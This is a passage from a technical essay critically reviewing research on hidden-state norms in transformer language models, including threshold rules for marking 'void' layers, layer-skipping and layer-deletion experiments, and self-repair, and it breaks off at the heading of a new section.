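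The massive activations that give the norm curve its jump, plateau and drop are close to constants, so the curve's shape need not reflect three stages of computation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these activations with their average values, LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on five tasks was 68.94 per cent, against 68.95 per cent before. When they set the activations to zero, accuracy fell to 36.75 per cent. The model depends on these activations, but they contain almost no information about the particular text. They draw attention from other tokens and so act as a bias that is the same for every input.

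The size of massive activations depends partly on training settings. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) varied the strength of weight decay and found that the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that strength, so four times as much decay would roughly halve the peak. They point out that size does matter in training, because normalisation shrinks a token's gradient in proportion to the norm of its activation vector.

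This is why studies of norms often exclude the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, an ordinary hidden state with 4,096 entries of typical size 0.3 would have a norm of about 19, while a token with an entry of 2,622 has a norm of at least 2,622. Averaged over 100 tokens, that one token raises the mean norm from 19 to about 45. Heimersheim and Turner left out the first position because its norm in GPT2-XL rose sharply in the early layers and shrank after layer 35. In models like Mistral-7B, punctuation and common words can have the same effect, so dropping the first token is not enough and using the median over tokens is safer.

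### The jump in the last layers

Many models also change hidden states sharply just before the output. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured the change in direction, not norm, using a score that runs from 0 for no turn to 1 for a complete reversal. Most middle layers scored below 0.1, which is a turn of less than 37 degrees. In models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families, the final layer turned the state considerably more. In deeper models, the sharp change often began one or two layers earlier.

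The jump in the score from the second-last layer to the last grows during training. In Pythia-1B, it was about 0.01 a fifth of the way through training and 0.11 at the end. The number of weight updates matters as well as the amount of text. Of two small models trained on 100 billion tokens each, the one with ten times as many updates had a jump almost four times as large.

Shibata and colleagues suspect that the last layer has to do extra work because the middle layers do too little. To test this, they trained models with an added penalty on changes of direction, weighted most heavily on late layers. The jump at the last layer shrank, and models of three sizes did better on standard tasks. When they penalized only the last layer, the jump moved to the layer before it. The jump is therefore not essential to good predictions, and its exact position is weak evidence of what the last layer in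 particular has to do.

Other possible causes can raise or lower the norm. The last layers have to bring the hidden state into a form that the output matrix can convert into scores, and some models shrink their massive activations there. Entropy neurons can lower the model's confidence by adding length to the hidden state in directions that have almost no direct influence on the scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* shows that GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 independent ones in its hidden states. A reader of Heimersheim and Turner's post suggested that a different tokeniser and output matrix might cause the late fall in the norm in GPT-Neo and Pythia models, but admitted that this was a guess made after seeing the curves.

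No experiment has yet separated these causes, so several simpler explanations remain for the late surge in the norm that Zhang and colleagues link to reasoning. Shibata and colleagues found the jump in direction on school science questions, but also on Wikipedia text and on passages with a missing last word.

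## How a threshold turns norm changes into a map of active layers

Identifying idle layers by how little they change the norm requires a threshold for how small a change counts. A fixed cutoff is a poor choice because norms differ widely between models and grow with depth in most of them. Shemiranifar instead compares each layer's signed norm change with the changes earlier layers made to the same token. The method, L2 Adaptive Computation, was originally designed to stop a network early.

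### A rule for stopping early

Adaptive computation lets a network use less computation on easy inputs than on hard ones. Alex Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) did this with a trained "halting unit", whose output determines the probability that the computation continues. *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence* (2023) describes a version in which the network sums the unit's scores at each step and stops when the total passes a threshold. An extra term in the training loss encourages fewer steps.

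In *L2 Norm Guided Adaptive Computation* (2023), Shemiranifar and Dehghani replaced the trained unit with a rule based on the norm. The rule treats a change in the norm as progress and stops computation when a step changes the norm too little. It adds no trainable parts or loss terms. They report that it matched the best existing methods on a complex synthetic task and made image classification more accurate and more efficient.

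That success doesn't show that the rule can identify idle layers in a language model. The original rule could run during training, so a network could adapt to it, for example by making large norm changes until its computation was finished. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models were trained without the rule, and nothing in their training tied a small norm change to finished computation.

The rule has three versions, which differ in how many tokens they combine into one norm. The per-token version computes a norm for each token, the per-example version computes one for all the tokens in a text, and the per-batch version computes one for all the texts that the model is processing together. Suppose a batch contains two texts of two tokens each, with token norms of 3 and 4 in the first text and 5 and 12 in the second. The per-example norms are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √(25 + 144) = 13, and the per-batch norm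 is √(25 + 169), or about 13.9.

Pooling works badly when one token has a massive activation. If 99 tokens have norm 19 and one has norm 2,622, the pooled norm is about 2,629. Doubling the norms of all 99 ordinary tokens would raise the pooled norm by less than 1 per cent. For language models, Shemiranifar uses the per-token version, which avoids this problem.

### The rule on five layers

Let δ_t be the signed norm change at layer t. After each layer, the rule finds the largest and smallest changes so far, including the current one, and computes a threshold:

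λ_t = α × (largest change so far − smallest change so far)

The layer is a void if δ_t is below λ_t. The parameter α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and a higher value produces more voids. Shemiranifar's main experiments use 0.8. Here is the rule at that setting, for a token whose norm changes by 10, 4, 1, 2 and 12 over five layers:

| Layer | Change | Largest minus smallest so far | Threshold | Result |
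|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | active |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | void |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 7.2 | void |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 7.2 | void |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 8.8 | active |

Used as a stopping rule, the method would have ended the computation after layer 2, before layer 5, which makes the largest change. The 2025 paper instead lets the token continue through the remaining layers and labels each layer separately.

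Now suppose that layer 1 changes the norm by 5 instead of 10. At layer 2, the difference between the largest and smallest changes is only 1, so the threshold is 0.8 and layer 2 becomes active, even though its own change is still 4. Layers 3 and 4 remain voids, with a threshold of 3.2. A layer's label therefore depends partly on the norm changes at earlier layers.

It also depends on their order. If the original five changes came in ascending order, as 1, 2, 4, 10 and 12, the thresholds would be 0, 0.8, 2.4, 7.2 and 8.8, and every layer would be active. The threshold never falls as a token moves through the layers, because the largest change so far can't get smaller and the smallest can't get larger. A change of 4 may therefore count as activity in an early layer but not in a later one. A stopping rule has to rely on the changes so far because it is applied before the later layers run, but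 a map of active layers could use all the changes, since it is drawn afterwards.

The requirement at α = 0.8 is strict for a token whose norm never falls. A layer that makes the smallest change so far is active only if that change is at least 44 per cent of the largest (0.8 divided by 1.8). Once some layer has made a change close to zero, a later layer's change must reach almost 80 per cent of the largest.

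If an earlier layer has shortened the hidden state, even the largest increase so far can be a void. With changes of 10, −5 and 12, the threshold at the third layer is 0.8 × (12 − (−5)) = 13.6, so the increase of 12 is too small. At α = 1, a single decrease makes every later layer a void. A layer that shortens the hidden state is always a void, because the threshold is never negative. A layer that mainly erases old content could therefore contribute a lot to the computation and never be marked as active.

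The number of voids also depends on α. In the five-layer example, there are three at α = 0.8, two at 0.5 and none at 0.1. Shemiranifar varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and the share of active layers fell as α rose. According to the paper, the best value depends on factors such as the complexity of the input. No measurement independent of the rule shows which value separates working layers from idle ones, so the number of voids found in a model depends partly on which α the experimenter chooses.

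The 2025 paper modifies the threshold formula by no longer taking the absolute value of the difference between the largest and smallest changes. Shemiranifar writes that this helps the threshold "better capture the subtle changes in L2-norm". But the largest change is never below the smallest, so the difference is never negative and the two formulas always give the same threshold. Taking the absolute value of each layer's change would have affected the results, because a layer that shortened the state by 12 would then count as highly active.

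### Growth without voids and voids without idleness

When the norm grows exponentially, each layer's change is the largest so far. The threshold is a fraction of the difference between that change and a smaller positive number, so it can never exceed the change. Steady exponential growth therefore produces no voids at any value of α. In the previous section's 48-layer model, where the norm grows by 4.5 per cent per layer, Shemiranifar's rule marks all 48 layers as active, compared with 29 under a fixed cutoff of 10.

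This result is reasonable for that model because its layers are all alike. But the rule would give the same result if each layer in the first half lengthened the state by 4.5 per cent but did nothing useful.

Now suppose that the starting norm is 1 and each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the residual stream. The norm after t layers is √(1 + t), so the changes get steadily smaller:

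| Layer | Change | Threshold at α = 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0 | active |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.077 | active |
| 6 | 0.196 | 0.174 | active |
| 7 | 0.183 | 0.185 | void |
| 8 | 0.172 | 0.194 | void |

Under the rule, every layer from the seventh on counts as a void. In a 32-layer model, that would be 26 layers, even though each adds exactly as much as the first. The updates turn the state gradually less as it grows, from 45 degrees at layer 1 to 10 degrees at layer 32. One could argue that later layers therefore matter less, but this doesn't justify a cutoff between layers 6 and 7, where the turn only falls from 22 to 21 degrees and nothing else changes.

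Which layers count as voids also depends on the length of the embedding. If the same 32 layers add the same updates to a starting vector of length 10, the norm change falls only from 0.050 at the first layer to 0.044 at the last, and there are no voids.

Real models do not follow this pattern exactly, but Peri-LN models, whose updates have about equal variance, can come close. In such a model, the rule could produce many voids near the end just because the norm of a sum of perpendicular vectors grows more slowly with each vector added.

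The rule also ignores the overall size of the changes. Changes of 0.010, 0.004, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.012 give the same map as changes a thousand times as large. This lets researchers apply the rule to models with very different norms, but it also lets tiny fluctuations produce a map. In a post-norm model that returns every hidden state to exactly the same length, all changes are zero, so the threshold is zero and every layer is active. If rounding errors make the norm rise and fall slightly, some layers become voids.

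A massive activation has the opposite effect. In LLaMA2-7B, layer 2 raises the norm of the first token by roughly 2,600. From then on, the threshold for that token is at least about 2,100, so any later layer that makes an ordinary update counts as a void. The layers near the end that shrink the activation are also voids, because they reduce the norm.

### The maps for three models

Shemiranifar applied the rule at α = 0.8 to three instruction-tuned models, on BoolQ and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many school and university subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Each percentage in the table is the average share of layers active for a token. The ranges cover the three tests.

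| Model | Layers | Active in the prompt | Active in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 53–64% | 43–72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32 | 71–74% | 66–74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 29–36% | 30–36% |

The voids in Qwen cluster in the middle of the model. Layers 4 to 17 are active for less than a fifth of tokens, and layers 10 to 13 for almost none. Llama and Mistral have no long run of rarely active layers. Qwen's pattern fits the average norm changes, which in all three models tend to be smaller from about layer 5 to layer 15 than in earlier and later layers.

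Qwen's long run of voids could mean that its middle layers do less than Llama's, but the rule would also produce such a run if an early layer made an unusually large change and the middle layers were no less active than in other models. Telling these explanations apart requires either the size of the largest early change for individual tokens or a measure that does not depend on it, such as the angle by which each layer turns the state.

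Shemiranifar also interprets differences between the prompt and the response as a shift in computational requirements. Llama uses a smaller share of its layers for the response than for the prompt on MMLU (43 against 53 per cent) but a larger share on BoolQ (72 against 64 per cent). In Qwen, the two shares differ by at most one percentage point. The overall share of active layers therefore does not consistently reflect any difference in computation between reading and responding.

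The average norm was higher for prompts than for responses in all three models. Massive activations at the first token may explain part of this, because only the prompt includes that token. Shemiranifar does not report the averages without it.

The percentages also come from runs in which the model skipped the voids. If it skips layer 5, layer 6 receives a different hidden state and may change the norm by a different amount, which then affects the thresholds for all later layers. The resulting map therefore describes the altered model. An experimenter could instead run the intact model, record all the changes and label the layers afterwards. This would take no more computation, because even a skipped layer has to run before the rule can compare the norms before and after it.

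The paper is unclear about what skipping means. Its equation sets a token's hidden state to zero when the change is below the threshold, which would erase everything that earlier layers had added. Its limitations section has the phrase zeroing "activations of inactive layers", which would fit dropping only the current layer's update. The second reading better explains how active layers can follow voids in the map and how accuracy could stay close to normal in most of the tests.

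### Peaks across tokens

Zhang and colleagues also use a threshold that adapts to the data, but it compares tokens at the same layer. They call a token's norm a peak if it is far above the norms of other tokens in the same response, and they treat such peaks as moments of intense reasoning. The cutoff comes from the statistician John Tukey's 1977 rule for outliers:

cutoff = Q3 + τ × (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the norms lie below Q1 and a quarter lie above Q3. The multiplier τ is usually 1.5. If Q1 is 200 and Q3 is 220, the cutoff is 220 + 1.5 × 20 = 250, and a token with norm 260 is a peak. If the norms vary more, with Q1 at 180 and Q3 at 240, the cutoff is 330 and the same token is not a peak.

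The growth of norms with depth does not distort this comparison. If every norm at a layer were ten times as large, the cutoff would be too, and the same tokens would be peaks. For the same reason, the rule cannot show that one layer is more active than another. Layers 10 and 30 could have the same number of peaks even if the norms at layer 30 were much higher.

Zhang and colleagues need to find peaks while the model is still writing, before the final quartiles are known, so their program updates its estimates of Q1 and Q3 for each layer with every token. A norm of 260 might therefore be a peak near the start of a response but not later, once the model has produced more high-norm tokens. The program also sets a minimum for Q3 − Q1 so that the cutoff is not too close to Q3 when the norms are nearly equal.

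Tukey's rule will usually find a few peaks in any long response, even if the norms vary at random. If the norms are normally distributed, the cutoff at τ = 1.5 is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.35 per cent of tokens exceed it, or about 7 in a response of 2,000 tokens. At τ = 0.5, almost 180 would. Finding peaks is therefore not evidence of special moments in the computation. Stronger evidence would be many more peaks than expected by chance, or an independent sign that something important happens at those tokens.

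Zhang and colleagues tested several values of τ in an intervention that sends high-norm states through the same layer again. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy was similar at 1.5, 3 and 6 but much lower at 0.5. If the norms were normally distributed, the cutoff at τ = 6 would be almost nine standard deviations above the mean, and the intervention would almost never run. If the intervention caused the improvement at τ = 6, the real norms must have a long upper tail, and reprocessing the many states between the cutoffs for τ = 1.5 and τ = 6 must have added little.

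### A border at three-quarters of the depth

Zhang and colleagues divide the model into stages with a fixed border at three-quarters of the depth, not with either threshold, and treat the layers after the border as the late, reasoning-heavy part. They chose this position partly for convenience and then checked it with a change-point search, which looks for the place where a curve is best divided in two. The search consistently put the border in roughly the last quarter of several Qwen3 models.

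The search used the activity of reasoning features, not the norm, so it is not direct evidence of a break in the norm. But it would be natural to apply the same procedure to norms, and a smooth norm curve shows what would happen.

A 36-layer model whose norm grows by about 11.8 per cent at every layer, from 1 to 55, has no border between stages. A search for the split that minimises the variance within the two segments will still choose one after layer 27, three-quarters of the way through. If depth is treated as continuous, the best split is about 0.76 of the way through.

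The position of the best split depends only weakly on the growth rate. In the 48-layer example, where the norm grows about eightfold overall, the best split comes after layer 32, or two-thirds of the way through. It comes at about 0.73 of the depth for 30-fold growth and 0.78 for 100-fold growth. Models whose norms grow at quite different rates can therefore all seem to enter a new stage at about the same relative depth.

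Zhang and colleagues describe their search as choosing the split with the largest difference between the two means, and say that this is equivalent to minimising the variance within the segments. It is not. If a share s of the layers comes before the split, and D is the difference between the means, minimising the variance within the segments is the same as maximising

s × (1 − s) × D²

The factor s × (1 − s) is largest when the segments have equal length and becomes very small when one contains only a layer or two. The difference in means alone has no such penalty. In the 36-layer model, the two criteria choose different borders:

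| Split | Mean norm before | Mean norm after | Difference | s × (1 − s) × D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 18 | 3.4 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 118 |
| After layer 27 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 168 |
| After layer 35 | 13.1 | 55.0 | 41.9 | 47 |

The difference in means is largest when the last layer is separated from all the others. If the norm instead rises in a straight line, by 1 at each of 36 layers, the difference in means is 18 wherever the split is. The first criterion then gives no unique split, while the second puts the split exactly in the middle.

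The border also depends on the plot's scale. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, the same search puts the border in the 36-layer model at layer 18 instead of layer 27. A border that moves this far with the choice of scale is unlikely to be a feature of the model's computation.

This doesn't show that the curves in Qwen3 are smooth exponentials. In the 36-layer example, by layer 27 the norm has reached 20, more than a third of its final value. Zhang and colleagues describe the norm in Qwen3 as "relatively stable" over the first three-quarters of the layers, which suggests a sharper rise than steady growth would produce. One could test this by fitting the logarithm of the norm on new prompts, with and without a break, and comparing the fits.

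The three-quarters figure also fits some models better than others. In Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning features often stand out only in the last few layers, where the norm also rises. The paper's general definition of "significant reasoning layers" is still the final 25 per cent, or the last 20 layers of the 80-layer Llama model.

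## What happens when low-change layers are skipped

If voids do little for a token, a model should answer about as well without them. Shemiranifar tested this by running three instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks, first with every layer and then without the layers that the threshold rule marked as voids at α = 0.8. MMLU and GPQA Diamond questions have four answer choices. The prompts contained no worked examples. The last two columns give the average share of layers that a token used in the runs with skipping.

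| Model | Test | All layers | Voids skipped | Change | Layers used, prompt | Layers used, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 61.18 | 60.42 | −0.76 | 53% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA Diamond | 29.11 | 30.53 | +1.42 | 62% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | BoolQ | 76.38 | 75.92 | −0.46 | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.70 | 59.29 | −0.41 | 71% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | GPQA Diamond | 13.88 | 18.36 | +4.48 | 74% | 74% |
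| Mistral-7B | BoolQ | 84.98 | 83.18 | −1.80 | 71% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 69.24 | 71.29 | +2.05 | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 34.78 | 33.33 | −1.45 | 32% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 86.40 | 83.81 | −2.59 | 36% | 36% |

Of the nine scores, three rose and six fell, with an average change of almost exactly zero. Shemiranifar concludes that layers contribute unequally and that skipping most of them can improve a model on some tasks. The most surprising result is that Qwen's MMLU score rose even though it skipped about 70 per cent of its layers for a typical token.

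### Gains close to chance

Two of the three gains are on GPQA Diamond, where Mistral scored far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Answer format is a likelier cause of such low scores than lack of knowledge, because the scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't read it. Suppose Mistral was right on 28 per cent of the answers that the program could read. A rise from 13.88 to 18.36 would then mean that the share of readable answers rose from about half to about two-thirds. The whole gain could come from this change, with no improvement in how well Mistral answered the science questions. Shemiranifar does not report how many answers were unreadable.

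Llama's gain on the same test is too small to interpret. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a single run scoring around 30 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, more than twice the gain.

Qwen's gain on MMLU is less likely to be chance, because the full test has about 14,000 questions and sampling error alone would rarely produce a two-point difference. But at the same setting Qwen lost 2.6 points on BoolQ, which is also more than expected by chance with about 3,000 questions. If the skipped layers did nothing, neither score should have changed much.

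When Shemiranifar varied α on BoolQ, accuracy in Llama and Mistral generally fell as α rose and the models skipped more layers, as one would expect if many of the voids contribute something. In Qwen, accuracy generally rose with α and peaked at α = 1.0, where the model used only about 20 per cent of its layers.

Qwen's result fits the idle-layer claim badly, although it looks like support at first. For a given set of norm changes, every void at α = 0.1 is also a void at α = 1.0, so a low α picks out the clearest cases. Skipping only those layers should be safest, but in Qwen it did more harm than skipping them along with many others. The layers must therefore interact in a way that a count of idle layers doesn't capture.

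### Three maths problems

An appendix to the paper gives one problem from the MATH dataset for each of the three models. Each model gets its problem wrong when run in full and right when its voids are skipped, and Shemiranifar presents skipping as a way to correct hallucinations. Llama's problem is to find where the lines s = 9 − 2t and t = 3s + 1 meet. The full model answers (3, 3), and the model with skipped voids gives the correct answer, (1, 4).

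The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.6, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If an intact model solves a problem half the time, a quarter of pairs of its runs will have a wrong answer followed by a right one. Three such pairs are easy to find in a large dataset, whether or not skipping helps. The examples also use different values of α, 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.80 for Mistral.

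The reduced models' answers also have problems. Mistral reaches the correct total of 6, but its working gives x = 1 as the solution for x below −5. Qwen correctly finds three values of k that satisfy an equation, begins to state the result, and then repeats the word "three" until the output ends. Loops like this are common in damaged models, and a test that only checks the chosen option would miss them.

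### A missing control and an unclear operation

The experiment has no control that skips the same number of layers at random. If skipping a random 70 per cent of Qwen's layers for each token reduced its MMLU score to 25, the norm rule would be finding layers that Qwen can do without. If random skipping left the score at 68, the rule would add very little, and the result would mainly show how well Qwen tolerates skipped layers on MMLU.

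The random layers should also come from similar depths, since Qwen's voids are mostly in the middle, where skipping does less damage than in the first few layers. Always skipping middle layers, without measuring norms, might work just as well.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether skipping a void erases the token's whole hidden state or, more plausibly, drops only the void's own update. The linked code should show the exact operation. If part of each update was kept, "30 per cent of the layers" would overstate how much was removed from Qwen.

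That possibility deserves attention because other researchers, who delete layers outright, find that models break down much sooner.

### What survives when researchers delete layers

Deleting layers makes a model smaller and faster, and two papers from March 2024 showed how many layers can be deleted. Men and colleagues ran a model on text from books and computed each layer's Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. A layer that rotated every state by 26 degrees would score about 0.10. The researchers then permanently deleted the lowest-scoring layers, so every token skipped them.

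They deleted nine of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, which held about 27 per cent of its parameters. The table compares the result with LaCo, an earlier method that merges similar layers and shrank the model by the same amount. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in XSum it summarises a news article.

| Test | Intact | Lowest Block Influence deleted | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
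| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| BoolQ | 71.6 | 74.7 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| XSum | 19.4 | 0.7 | 15.6 |

Removing the nine layers chosen by Block Influence destroyed the model's ability to summarise, even though those layers seem useless or slightly harmful if you look only at the first two rows. With LaCo, the model could still summarise fairly well but did little better than guessing on MMLU. Shemiranifar's void experiment used MMLU, BoolQ and another multiple-choice test, so it measured the kind of performance that holds up best when layers are chosen for removal by how little they change the hidden state.

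Perplexity results are grounds for the same caution. Men and colleagues found that deleting nine layers from a compressed copy of Llama2-7B made it much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. Its MMLU score barely changed, going from 43.2 to 43.4.

ShortGPT also tested choosing which layers to remove by the norm of the hidden state. It treated layers with higher norms as less important, the opposite of the idea that high norms mark reasoning. Norms rise with depth, so this method removed the deepest layers first. It worked well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity. A measure close to relative update size did better, and Block Influence did best.

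Removing late layers generally did little damage, but the last layer was an exception. Removing it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.4, while removing only its attention sublayer made almost no difference. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP works as part of the step that turns hidden states into token scores. If so, a large change at the last layer may matter to the output but have little to do with reasoning.

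Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted a single block of neighbouring layers. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output had the smallest angle between them at the last token of a text. After deleting it, they usually "healed" the model with a little further training.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as the deleted block grew, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the first generation of Qwen models. These figures make it plausible that 26 to 34 per cent of Mistral's layers could be skipped in the void experiment. The 70 per cent skipped in Qwen2.5 is far outside the range, and Shemiranifar did no healing.

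The result has possible explanations besides a problem with the code. Qwen2.5 is newer than the models in the deletion study, and skipping a layer separately for each token may do less harm than deleting it for all tokens. The second explanation is weak for layers 10 to 13, though, because nearly all tokens skipped them.

### Multiple choice, generation and reasoning

Men and colleagues found that deleting layers hurt performance on text generation more than on multiple choice. They suspect that errors accumulate, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one. If so, the deleted layers matter a little for every token, but the effect is noticeable only in long outputs. Larger models seem less affected. Deleting a similar share of Llama2-13B's layers lowered its XSum score from 23.5 to 17.6.

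Gromov and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that deep layers are needed more for reasoning than for recalling facts. In Llama-2-70B, deleting any number of layers reduced accuracy on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy stayed roughly flat over a range of deletions on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as it had on ordinary MMLU.

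These results suggest that the damage doesn't depend simply on whether a test is multiple choice or requires generation. Performance fell at once on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice, but not on the written version of MMLU, which requires the model to generate many tokens. Gromov and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that deeper layers support reasoning. The evidence is thin, because the intact model scored only about 43 per cent on the written version, compared with 69 per cent on the ordinary one. Writing out its reasoning was already lowering its score, which left less room for further damage to show.

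The meaning of "reasoning" is also unclear here. HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations and doesn't require a model to write out a chain of inferences. One could equally say that it measures how well a model predicts text, an ability that declines in proportion to the number of layers deleted.

Healing, the further training done after layers are deleted, makes it even harder to tell what those layers did. Gromov and colleagues tried deleting the deepest layers, except for the last one, without measuring similarity. Without healing, MMLU accuracy soon fell to near chance. With healing, this method worked almost as well as choosing layers by similarity. They conclude that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and teaches the model little that is new. The need for repair implies that the remaining layers relied on something the deleted layers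 did.

### Redundant by which test?

A layer can be redundant without being idle in the sense that the void claim requires. For example, two neighbouring layers may both be active but do similar work, so that a model can lose either but not both.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests of whether layers are equivalent. One copies a layer's weights over another's, so that the first layer's computation runs twice and the second's doesn't run at all. The other swaps the two layers' positions, so that both still run but in a different order. Garcia measures how much each intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

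The two tests can lead to different choices of which layers to remove. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by the copying test did several times as much harm as removing those chosen by the trading test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well. Garcia also tried a standard measure of similarity between hidden states at different layers. For Qwen3-8B, this measure selected layer 7, whose removal raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent. The trading test selected layer 17, whose removal raised it by 2.5 per cent. With three layers removed, perplexity rose by 24.3 per cent using the similarity measure and 10.2 per cent using the trading test.

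So a measure of how similar hidden states are can miss layers that are much better candidates for removal. The signed norm change contains less information than such a measure because it reduces each hidden state to a single number. Garcia did not test the signed norm change, but there is no obvious reason why it should identify better candidates.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) runs a harsher version of the copying test. It first confirms that Llama2-7B can lose a few middle layers without catastrophic failure. It then replaces the middle layers with copies of the centre one, so the model runs the same layer many times in a row. This does more damage than any other change in the paper, and much more than skipping those layers. The paper infers that the middle layers have different functions from one another.

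That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Running one layer ten times may add roughly the same vector to the residual stream each time, pushing the hidden state far outside the range that later layers can handle. The model could then fail even if its middle layers were nearly interchangeable. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a model's tolerance of skipping a layer as a sign that the layer has no function of its own.

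### A model that learned to skip

All of these experiments alter a model after training. If middle layers are unnecessary for easy tokens, a model that can learn when to skip them should gain from doing so. Lawson and Aitchison (2025) built such a model to test this in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*.

The model has 12 layers. In each layer of the first half, a small trained gate computes a number from the token's hidden state, and the model keeps a running total of these numbers. Once the total reaches 1, the token skips the layers from there to the matching point in the second half. For example, a token whose total reaches 1 just before layer 5 skips layers 5 to 8 and rejoins at layer 9. Other tokens can't attend to it in the layers it skips.

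Norm growth was a practical obstacle to this design. Layer 9 has to take hidden states both from layer 8 and directly from layer 4, whose norms would differ quite a bit in a pre-norm model. Lawson and Aitchison therefore used the sandwich scheme to limit the growth.

The model hardly skipped anything when it was trained only to predict text. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ordinary training does not reward saving computation, so a gate in front of a useless layer could stay open without raising the training loss. Lawson and Aitchison then added a penalty that pushed the gates towards a chosen level of skipping. The model skipped more, but its predictions were no better than those of ordinary models with fewer layers and the same estimated computation.

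In this design, a model that gates its layers separately for each token did not beat one that uses the same smaller number of layers for every token. It ought to have done so if some tokens needed the middle layers much more than others. Lawson and Aitchison had hoped for an improvement and point out that one might still appear at much larger scales, where middle layers seem more redundant. Their models were much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on only about 10 billion tokens, so the result doesn't rule out voids in larger models.

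### Self-repair

The hydra effect, or self-repair, can also let a model keep working without a layer that was contributing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, on a broad sample of ordinary text.

They first measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its output contributes to the correct next token's logit (the model's score for that token before softmax), excluding any effect through later layers. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and ran the rest of the model normally. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 after this replacement, later components have made up the other 0.3.

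Many heads in later layers showed this pattern. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head than with it. So predictions can improve after a component is skipped even if that component was helping. McGrath and colleagues had earlier found self-repair after removing entire layers, which is closer to skipping a void.

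One cause is that some MLP neurons routinely erase part of what earlier components wrote. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.3. If the head is missing, the MLP has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda found that a small set of neurons does most of the erasing, and that the set changes from prompt to prompt.

The other cause is the norm itself. The final normalisation divides the hidden state by a factor S that is proportional to its norm. If removing a head shortens the state, the new factor S′ is smaller and the whole vector comes out larger, including everything that other components wrote in favour of the correct token. The resulting change in that token's logit is

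(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in the norm offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this passive rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

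This second kind of repair probably matters less for voids. If a layer left the norm unchanged and later updates are unrelated to its own, removing its update leaves the final norm about the same, so S/S′ stays close to 1. If the layer shortened the hidden state, removing it makes the final state longer and weakens the remaining contributions. Normalisation compensates more for the removal of layers that lengthen the state. Comparing accuracy after skipping could therefore make a void look more important than a high-growth layer that contributed just as much. Erasing neurons could bias the comparison the other way, and nobody has measured either effect for voids.

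Skipping a void while holding every later update at its original value would show what the void wrote directly into the prediction, without later layers compensating for its absence. Skipping it and letting the later layers run freely would show whether they had used its output, since their updates could be compared with the originals. Csordás and colleagues made the second kind of comparison for ordinary layers and found that nearly all of them seem to matter for the token the model is currently predicting. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* applied their methods to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found under-used depth at every size, although it describes some of its own measures as unstable. A void could count as idle only if skipping it made no difference in either comparison.

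## Whether norm changes line up with stages found by other methods

Skipping a layer shows how much a model depends on it but not what the layer does. Several groups have looked for stages using evidence other than activation norms, such as neuron types, probe results, attention patterns and the directions of hidden states.

### Four stages of inference

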